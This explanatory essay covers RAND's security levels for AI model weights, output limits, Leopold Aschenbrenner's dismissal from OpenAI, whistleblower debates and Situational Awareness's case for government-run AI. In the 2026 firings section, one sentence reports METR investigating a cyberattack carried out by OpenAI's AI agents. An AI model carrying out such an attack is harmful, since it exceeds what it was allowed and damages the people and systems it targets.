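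With these benchmarks, readers can at least start to compare labs. If one lab has two-party control but poor network monitoring and another has the reverse, both fall short of SL3, which calls for both measures. Being good at one doesn't make up for lacking the other, because a thief can choose the easier route.

At SL4 the lab stops relying on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware for its most important defences. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines and limits how fast data can leave them, for example by using cables that can't carry more. Requests to the model pass through simple special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Any change to the code that controls access has to wait at least 24 hours for approval, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The security team grows to about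 100 people, compared with the larger of two dozen people or 5% of all staff at SL3. The team can also veto product decisions, and the lab vets its investors.

At SL5 the lab keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network, apart from approved transfers of the weights in sealed devices. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. If the lab loses an encryption key, it loses the data for good, because a thief could also use any method of recovering the key.

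RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test. RAND raises the number because more capable attackers have more zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Two layers may be enough against an attacker who has one or two zero-days, but not against one who has 50.

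### What an output limit achieves

Output limits rely on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. An answer takes up a few kilobytes, while the weights of a frontier model may take up a terabyte or more, so stealing the weights over a connection fast enough for answers can still be very slow.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief can copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and finish overnight before anyone comes to work. At 1 megabyte a second, the copy takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, which gives the security team more than a week to notice.

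The limits in the benchmarks are much tighter. RAND's example for the server on which researchers run their own code is 400 kilobytes an hour, and at that speed a terabyte would take about 285 years. But a thief may not need the whole terabyte, because he can store each weight less precisely and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises labs to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. The 2026 compression study supports this caution. Its method shrank weights more than sixteenfold, which would cut the 11.6 days to about 17 hours.

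The figures are illustrative, and they don't all agree. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights, but also suggests allowing up to 50 accounts a gigabyte each per month. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out a terabyte in 20 months. The theft would be slow and conspicuous, but its rate would far exceed 1% a year.

Strict limits can also interfere with the lab's business. The example limit for SL4 is 5% of the size of the weights per year, over all connections to the protected machines. For a terabyte model, that comes to about 1.6 kilobytes, or perhaps 260 words, a second, far too little for a popular chatbot. The lab could run many protected sites, each with its own copy and its own limit, but then it would have more copies to guard. RAND says that choosing the right threshold needs more research.

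### The level no lab could reach

The report's best-known finding is that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. The researchers judged that products already on the market were not enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A lab could keep a model on an isolated network, but a lab that sells access to its model has to connect it to customers somehow.

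RAND proposed a hardware security module for AI. Existing modules are sealed devices that hold encryption keys and use them on request without revealing them. The new kind would hold the whole model, answer questions and allow limited further training, but have no function for releasing the weights. The researchers knew of no such device and listed unsolved design problems, such as how to copy a model to new machines quickly when demand rises.

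A lab would need the government's help with other parts of SL5. Intelligence agencies know which suppliers other states have compromised, and they can help protect staff from foreign recruiters. The benchmark requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence, which private companies have little experience providing on their own. RAND later published a report on how the US government and the labs could strengthen security together.

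"Not possible" applies only to SL5, which covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The researchers also deliberately left out measures that required new scientific research or might never work. They expected some of the work to take years, which is a reason to start before a model needs the protection.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, which would make much of SL4 and SL5 a waste of money and research time. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case a lab could spend heavily on SL5 and still have its model stolen. RAND took a position between the two, which doesn't in itself make it more likely to be correct.

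They also argued about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or unworkable. Restricted interfaces make the choice easier, since a researcher who can use the model but not copy it poses much less risk, but some research needs the full weights.

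RAND also reported a "heated debate" among experts about output limits. Supporters said the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while opponents said they were ineffective and very harmful to it. The experts may have had different uses in mind, since a strict limit is much easier to work with on a research server where a few people read short results than on machines that serve millions of customers.

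The experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which mattered most. A lab that can't afford every measure therefore can't use the benchmarks to decide which to drop. RAND advises labs to finish one level before starting the next, unless they have to reach several levels within a few years. In that case, it advises starting early on whatever takes longest.

The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and many independently stressed good basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its network. They also had high hopes for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. In an ideal version, only approved code could decrypt the weights, and that code could return only the model's answers. In mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips, and existing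 versions didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

### What the levels leave open

The benchmarks rest on judgement. Experts estimated which attacks would work, and RAND's researchers, after more consultation, decided which defences would stop them. Nobody tested these judgements by building an SL4 system and hiring a team to break into it. The definitions are also vague. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them, but neither phrase has a probability attached. RAND describes the benchmarks as a rough tool, not a standard labs should have to meet, though some labs later adopted the levels in their own policies.

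The researchers didn't audit any lab, so the report can't show which security level OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reached in May 2024. RAND says many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. It warns that if AI improves rapidly, sufficient security will take much more investment than labs seem likely to make by default. This warning is a forecast for the industry and doesn't show that any particular company was careless.

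The study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out algorithmic secrets and sabotage of training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed algorithmic secrets for RAND in 2026. The omission matters for a case like Ding's, which didn't involve weights. Some SL3 measures, such as staff screening and monitoring, might have helped catch him, but the restricted interfaces would not have.

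RAND also does not say which level any particular model needs. That depends on how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands and who would want to steal it. A lab can use the benchmarks to estimate whether its defences would stop a criminal gang, but it still has to decide whether that is enough protection. In 2024 there was no settled method for deciding this, and RAND called the assessment of large-scale risks from AI models "a nascent field".

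## The security memo and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

RAND's study did not establish how well OpenAI guarded its models and methods. On 4 June 2024, five days after the study came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner said publicly that OpenAI had guarded them badly. He said he had sent board members a memo about the problem, and that OpenAI later fired him partly for sending it. OpenAI denies that his concerns about security led to his departure.

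Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19, first in his class. He then worked for the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The foundation and the exchange both collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

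The public first heard of the dismissal in April 2024, when Woo and Palazzolo reported for the technology news site The Information that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). They relied on one unnamed person, and it wasn't clear what the two men had allegedly leaked. OpenAI had first investigated internally, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

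### His version

Aschenbrenner told his side in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with his friend Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster. He was also promoting his essays, released the same day, and an investment firm he was starting, so he stood to gain if people believed OpenAI should have listened to him. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from this interview.

Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently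 because the board had started pressing them about security. He said that human resources gave him an official warning, and that someone there told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he could have been more diplomatic. He also had disagreements with the leadership besides the memo. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and nearly all the employees signed a letter telling the board to resign. Aschenbrenner thought the board probably should resign, but he refused to sign because the letter didn't call for an independent board. He also asked whether OpenAI should build critical infrastructure with authoritarian governments.

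Even so, Aschenbrenner said, OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him. In spring 2024, he had a talk with a lawyer that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AGI, how much security it would need and whether the government should be involved, and asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues, searched his digital records and fired him.

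The alleged leak was a document about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had spent a day on it in 2023 and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. A link to internal slides remained, but outsiders couldn't open it. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He didn't think this was secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year horizon.

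This defence covers only part of the line. A research team's target for solving a technical problem isn't quite the same as a company's plan for when AGI will arrive, and outsiders couldn't learn from the target whether OpenAI had set timelines for preparedness. Still, the line seems to have been of little use to a rival or a spy. If it was the most sensitive thing in the document, the leak was trivial compared with the files that Linwei Ding took from Google.

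*Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited The Information for a more serious accusation, that Aschenbrenner had leaked to journalists. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI accused him only of sharing the document with the three researchers, though it also made two lesser complaints: that he had been unforthcoming, because he couldn't at first remember who had received it, and that he had discussed policy in ways the company disliked, for instance by telling someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.

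Patel suggested, in OpenAI's defence, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. But Patel also pointed out that the board was supposed to keep OpenAI to its mission, and it could hardly do that if employees weren't allowed to tell it about weak security. The chain-of-command complaint is also weaker if Aschenbrenner did show the memo to some of the company's leaders several weeks earlier.

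### What OpenAI says

OpenAI was slow to answer in public. It didn't respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and the blogger thezvi had still seen no reply more than a week after the interview, according to *OpenAI #8*. In July, spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* reports that the company had already told Business Insider it disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work".

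The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Aschenbrenner says he was told that the dismissal was "a firing and not a warning" because he already had a warning for the memo. He doesn't claim that OpenAI fired him for the memo alone. An employer who fires someone after a second offence might well say that the second offence led to the dismissal. OpenAI could also distinguish between his concerns, which it says it appreciated, and the way he raised them.

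But he also says OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was "a major reason" for firing him. If so, Bourgeois's statement was at best misleading. In the remarks the press quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied that he had received a warning, and she didn't address what he says OpenAI told him when it fired him.

The memo, the document Aschenbrenner shared, and his personnel record, including the warning, could settle much of this, but the public has seen none of them. Hindustan Times reported that he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" in the memo, but in the interview he used those words to describe what he had thought of the security. The best-known phrase about the memo may therefore not come from it, and the memo may have been milder or harsher. Without it, nobody outside can check whether he identified specific weaknesses, which a board could have asked managers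 to fix, or made a general argument about China.

Later reporting covers Aschenbrenner's character more than his dismissal. For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Goldman (2025) interviewed more than a dozen people who knew or had dealt with him. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, praised him for taking up a neglected proposal to watermark ChatGPT's text. A current OpenAI researcher said Aschenbrenner annoyed senior people "to a degree I found alarming".

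Several researchers also told Goldman that, at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner had casually told the head of Scale AI, another AI company, how many graphics processors OpenAI had. Two said they had overheard him. Aschenbrenner and the head of Scale AI both denied it through spokespeople. If the story is true, Aschenbrenner was careless with the kind of information he wanted OpenAI to protect, but Goldman says this was unrelated to his dismissal.

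### Which security incident?

The intrusion that the Times revealed in July 2024 happened early in 2023. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star's reprint of the Times article, Aschenbrenner sent the board his memo "after the breach" and alluded to the breach on a podcast. The dates make it doubtful that this breach was the incident that prompted him to go to the board, though the article naturally reads that way.

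Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI fired him "right before my cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. If OpenAI followed this custom, he can't have joined much before April 2023. Patel also said that the Superalignment team "had just started" when Aschenbrenner joined, and OpenAI didn't announce the team until July 2023. But Aschenbrenner said he had written the memo a few weeks before the incident. If the incident was an intrusion in early 2023, he would have had to be at OpenAI by around the start of that year, and would normally have passed his cliff before OpenAI fired him.

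He may have misremembered the order of events, or have been thinking of the day he heard about the intrusion, since executives told staff about it only in April 2023. OpenAI may have given him an unusual vesting schedule. Or he may have meant a different incident that isn't public. A footnote in Patel's transcript says that an earlier link there was to the wrong incident, but doesn't identify the right one.

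The Times may be right, but its article doesn't establish that Aschenbrenner meant the early-2023 intrusion. This matters for judging both him and OpenAI. The two stories may describe the same security failure, but if he meant another incident, OpenAI had at least two serious ones in about a year.

### Departures and exit agreements

Aschenbrenner's account probably received more attention because it followed a series of departures from OpenAI. On 14 May 2024, Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Fortune (2024) listed Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders among the safety researchers who had already left that year. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team.

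OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power for this work, and Aschenbrenner said the company had used the promise to recruit people and then broken it. He thought the right percentage was debatable, but that a company should keep such a commitment. He also said managers told him security was their top priority but didn't put it first when that would have cost serious money or required trade-offs.

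The blogger thezvi thought it highly plausible that Aschenbrenner's dismissal had contributed to Sutskever's and Leike's decisions to leave. Aschenbrenner didn't say so, and pointed to shifting priorities and the staff changes after the board, including Sutskever, fired Altman. Any of these could have led the two men to leave, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which did.

A dispute over exit agreements made Aschenbrenner's story more believable. Kokotajlo said that when he resigned in April, OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause barring him from criticising the company. If he refused, he would lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) within 60 days. He refused. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed an agreement, and he refused too. His case was less harsh because he was turning down an offer of unvested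 shares, not losing vested ones.

By early June OpenAI had promised to change these policies, though thezvi objected that saying it didn't "intend to enforce" the old agreements was weaker than cancelling them. The silence of other former employees was poor evidence against Aschenbrenner, because some of them may have signed away their right to criticise the company. The dispute doesn't show why OpenAI fired him.

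### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June, the same day as the interview, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, where one still worked. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name. Aschenbrenner's name isn't on the list. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

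The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than the public about their models' dangers and their own safeguards, but have little obligation to share it. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- A company should not stop people from criticising it over risks, or punish them for it by interfering with their vested equity.
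- It should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It should support open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The third principle would have covered Aschenbrenner's memo to the board. It is less clear that any of the four would have covered the document he shared. He says he sent it to get feedback, not to raise an alarm, and OpenAI says it contained confidential information. A company that accepted all four principles could still have given the same reason for dismissing him as OpenAI did.

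The fourth principle drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted the case for some whistleblower protection but thought this proposal would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which could be "outright dangerous". He also feared it would undermine an unwritten understanding that staff could discuss the dangers of AI in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. The signatories did expect employees to use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. Until then, employees would be free to go straight to the public, so Achiam's objection was fair for any company without such a channel.

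The principle also conflicts with the measures RAND recommends to guard against insider threats. Logging every sensitive action and restricting copying make it harder for employees to take documents out, whether they are spies or whistleblowers. An anonymous channel to people with authority to see the evidence eases the conflict, because whistleblowers then have less reason to take documents out.

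Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who previously worked at Anthropic, said he had no complaint about either company and wanted to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

### Three more dismissals in 2026

The question of what safety researchers may tell outsiders came up again on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* compared the case with Aschenbrenner's. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, the company had been looking for the source of a news story about the design of its new model, Astra. Investigators suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an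 outside safety researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents. He says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier.

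Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The case resembles Aschenbrenner's in 2024, but that doesn't confirm his account. OpenAI may have had good reasons in one case and not in the other, and it again holds most of the evidence. Aschenbrenner's story may even have made the company more guarded. thezvi noted that, if his account is right, telling him the reason for his dismissal had only made OpenAI look worse (*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

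Balesni had shared a safety proposal with Greenblatt. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed the company's secrets first. Aschenbrenner also said he had removed sensitive material from his document, though he relied on custom rather than explicit permission. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

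## The "Situational Awareness" essays and the national security argument

Aschenbrenner published the 165-page Situational Awareness on the day his interview came out. Its essay "Lock Down the Labs" extends his complaint about OpenAI to all the leading American labs. It argues that the labs are about to give China the technology that will decide which country is the strongest in the world, and that the United States should protect that technology like its most secret weapons.

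### Six premises

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, but his argument needs these six:

1. AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may arrive by about 2027. It could then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human.
2. A country's lead in AI consists largely of its labs' model weights and algorithmic secrets.
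3. Foreign intelligence services can steal both.
4. The labs defend themselves like start-ups.
5. If the United States loses its lead, it also loses the time it needs to make superintelligence safe.
6. Only the government can provide enough protection.

Aschenbrenner thought model weights and algorithmic secrets needed protection at different times. In his view, stealing GPT-4 wouldn't help China much, so labs had a few years to prepare their defences for weights. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, because China could run many copies of it and catch up quickly, even from far behind. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, because labs were already looking for ways around the "data wall", the point at which they run out of internet text to train on. He expected them to get around it with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model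 learns from trial and error.

The third premise has the best support. Aschenbrenner lists things that states and other hackers have done, such as infiltrating a nuclear weapons programme that had no internet connection. These examples show that intelligence services are very capable, but they don't show that any has stolen from an AI lab. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that Chinese spies had fully penetrated every American lab and were downloading its research nightly. Andreessen gave no evidence for this in the quoted passage.

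The fourth premise rests mostly on Aschenbrenner's word. He says that thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, that labs barely check their backgrounds, and that researchers gossip about their work at parties in San Francisco. He had worked at only one of these labs, so his account of the others is second-hand.

The fifth premise is that a longer lead leaves more time for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months on alignment during the most dangerous period, but that with a lead of one or two months it could not. But a national lead over China doesn't give any one lab the same lead over its American rivals. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a single scale of capability and finds the top ten within about 0.2 units of each other. The best models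 were improving by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress. The top ten came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If one of these companies pauses for six months, an American rival may overtake it, however far behind China is. In *The Project*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner concedes that Western labs would have to coordinate to use their lead for safety.

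### From better locks to a government project

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to start with measures they could take on their own. They could copy secretive trading firms, which keep their methods from competitors even though an employee could give away the most valuable ones in an hour's conversation. He estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely.

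He thought that later, when China put its full effort into stealing AGI, labs would need much more:

- data centres with no outside network connection and the physical security of a military base, both for training models and for running them
- new hardware encryption, and close scrutiny of every supplier of hardware
- secure rooms of the kind used for secret intelligence, in which all researchers would work
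- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job
- approval by several people before anyone runs any code
- strict limits on outside software
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency, or a similar body, to break in.

Much of the security Aschenbrenner calls for resembles the upper levels in RAND's study, which he called the best public resource on the subject. He argues that companies can't achieve it alone because they can't threaten leakers with prison and know too little about how states attack. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal AGI weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability below 10%.

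In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. The labs might more or less voluntarily form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, rather than being fully nationalised, and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting this, not recommending it, but he also calls it the only sane option.

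The sixth premise does not show that the labs must merge. RAND also thought that labs would need help from the national security community to reach the highest security level, but the government could share intelligence about spies, vet staff and test defences while the companies remained separate. Aschenbrenner has other reasons for a single government project, chiefly that no chief executive should control a weapon this powerful, but he also says that security alone is nearly enough to justify it. The government's record weakens that claim, since his list of successful attacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A merged project would also put all the labs' secrets in one organisation.

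### Did Google DeepMind admit to "level 0"?

To show how bad security was, Aschenbrenner writes that Google DeepMind "at least straight-up admits" to being at level 0 on its own scale. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, sets out five levels of protection for model weights, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0, labeled "Status quo", consists of industry-standard controls such as multi-factor authentication, basic access limits and tests by hired attackers.

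The document doesn't state that Google is at level 0. Aschenbrenner inferred that admission from the phrase "status quo". His reading is reasonable, since the phrase most naturally means what Google was doing at the time, but it could also mean normal practice in the industry. The description of level 0 as "only the most banal and basic measures" is his judgement, not DeepMind's.

Aschenbrenner's account of what the levels above 0 are for is better supported. DeepMind says that its level 1 roughly matches RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates, and that its levels 3 and 4 roughly match RAND's levels 4 and 5, which are meant to stop states. If Google was at level 0, then by DeepMind's comparison it fell short of what RAND thought necessary against organised criminals. Aschenbrenner says stopping such criminals takes about level 1.5, which is slightly stricter than the comparison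 implies.

The framework was a plan for future models, and DeepMind aimed to have it working by early 2025. DeepMind promised to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the protection was ready. The first version didn't list the security level each capability required. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended levels that February.

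### What stolen secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He bases this on the rate of progress described in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, one of the Situational Awareness essays. He thinks better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, two years of progress are equivalent to 10 times as much computing power, and four years to 100 times as much.

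The estimate would put American labs two to four years ahead in their methods. For comparison, he guesses that American export controls on chips roughly triple Chinese labs' computing costs. By his figures, a Chinese lab could offset that increase by stealing about one year's progress.

Researchers have since produced very different estimates of the yearly gain:

- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments on small models and gets about 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023.
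- Ho and colleagues get about 6 times, but their three sets of models give results from 1 (no progress) to 50.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 times. It measures how fast the cost of matching an earlier model falls. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence.

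If each rate stayed constant, the gains would compound like this:

| Source | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Situational Awareness | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 36 | about 1,300 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 | 256 | about 66,000 |

Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress is not extreme. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, all of roughly threefold or fourfold progress a year. The trouble is that he treats all of this progress as something a spy could steal, which assumes that it is secret, that the thief can use all of it, and that the thief wouldn't have got it some other way.

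Much of the past algorithmic progress wasn't secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, which Google researchers published, and to Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind researchers published. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that labs used to publish nearly everything, but says they have stopped, so future progress would be worth more to a thief. He may be right, but then the past rate of progress is a poor guide to the value of future secrets.

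Both of these changes also help more when a developer uses more computing power. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If the same is true of newer secrets, they are worth less to a country with fewer chips, and export controls would reduce what China could gain from spying. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data. A researcher can't pass on a large dataset in conversation the way he could explain a new algorithm.

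Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure directly how much companies' private methods matter. Using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they separated the effects of computing power, progress shared across the field, and each company's own advantage. Among the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90% of performance. The computing power behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Private methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

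This suggests that chips matter more than secrets at the frontier. But the study assumes that each company's advantage stays constant over time, so it would not attribute a sudden breakthrough to the company that made it. Its data also end just as labs were starting to rely on the new reasoning methods that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

A more cautious version of his calculation gives a much smaller number. If American labs are one year ahead, their methods improve at his rate, and half of that improvement (on his logarithmic scale) becomes public anyway, stealing the rest would be equivalent to having 10 to the power 0.25, or about 1.8, times the computing power. At Epoch AI's rate, it would be about 3.2 times. Either would still be a valuable theft, but both are well below 10 to 100 times.

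MIRI's high figure supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than one might expect, because it describes how quickly developers can match an existing model, partly by using published methods and training on other models' outputs. If matching last year's best model takes a sixteenth of the computing power a year later, a rival can catch up quickly without espionage.

### The forecast that ran out in June 2026

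In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years. That period ended in June 2026. The forecast is hard to score because he gave no probability and didn't say which discoveries would count as key breakthroughs. Elsewhere in the essay he writes only that labs "may well" supply China with such breakthroughs.

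As of October 2026, no publicly known case establishes that the Chinese state stole such a breakthrough from an American frontier lab. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google don't qualify, because they took place before the essay came out and the judge overturned his espionage convictions. But spies try not to be noticed, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such theft happened.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that a few American labs would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. He thought leaks were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. China has stayed competitive, and the best-known example is DeepSeek.

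In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. It was the kind of advance that Aschenbrenner had predicted. OpenAI described the general idea but not the details of the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests.

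He might take this as a sign of a leak, but there are at least three other explanations, and each may partly explain R1.

The first is independent discovery. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes it more likely to reason as it did in the better attempts. DeepSeek had published the underlying algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, so it was clearly doing its own research in this area. OpenAI's release probably helped anyway, because it showed every competitor that the approach worked, which a lab can't keep secret once it sells the product.

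DeepSeek could also build on published work, including the transformer. Publication also helps American developers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that developers in both countries have kept adopting openly released models, and that scientists at American and Chinese institutions engage with Chinese models to a similar degree.

The third explanation is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the computation needed to train the teacher. Its developers had access to the teacher model itself, whereas a competitor using OpenAI's service sees only the text it returns.

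OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In the version of the R1 paper published in Nature that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages they trained on might contain text written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused and have an interest in tighter rules, and outsiders can't easily check their claims. The alleged conduct would also be a violation of the terms of service by customers rather than a case of spies breaking into a lab's network.

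To stop distillation, a lab has to detect suspicious accounts, show users less of a model's reasoning, or sell access to fewer people. Background checks and guarded buildings don't stop someone from opening an account and querying the model.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that contracts and trade secret law can protect specific information but don't stop general expertise from spreading. Aschenbrenner worried about this too. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

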